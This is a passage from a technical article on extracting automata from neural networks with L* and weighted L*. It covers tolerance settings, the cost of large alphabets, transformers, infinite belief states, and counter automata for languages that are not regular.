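The tolerance also partly determines which automaton the method finds. On another synthetic set, with a tolerance of 0.1, the method accepted a one-state automaton that disagreed with the network on 37.6 percent of predictions. With a tolerance of 0.05 and no cutoff for unlikely strings, it found one with 152 states, and the disagreement fell to 9.3 percent.

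### Large alphabets, transformers and unbounded memory

L* must query every symbol in every state. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* names this as the main reason it does not scale to large alphabets. Newer algorithms related to L* still have this problem. In *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2025), which deals with automata that read infinite strings, the upper bound on membership queries grows with the alphabet size times the square of the number of states. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, an automaton of only 100 states would need five million transitions.

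Weighted L* uses only a model's predictions, so it can also be applied to a transformer. Weiss and colleagues caution that the analogy to probabilistic automata (PDFAs) then "breaks down". Since a transformer carries no single state from symbol to symbol, an extracted automaton would summarize its predictions but not resemble how it computes them.

A small alphabet does not guarantee a small automaton either. The Mess3 source has three symbols, but its ideal predictor needs infinitely many belief states, so L* would keep finding new ones if it compared predictions exactly. Treating predictions as equal when they differ by less than a set tolerance can make the number of states finite.

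The same difficulty arises with accept-or-reject languages that are not regular. *Efficient Learning of Weak Deterministic Büchi Automata* notes that L* would never finish on a language that requires a stack. For the networks trained on balanced parentheses, L* could only keep adding levels of nesting until time ran out.

Automata with a counter, which can recognize aⁿbⁿ at every length, may describe such networks better than finite automata do. *Learning Deterministic One-Counter Automata in Polynomial Time* (2025) gives an efficient method for learning them. Merrill and Tsilivis suggest extracting counter automata from LSTMs, whose memory cells can count, and expect that state merging could be adapted to do this.
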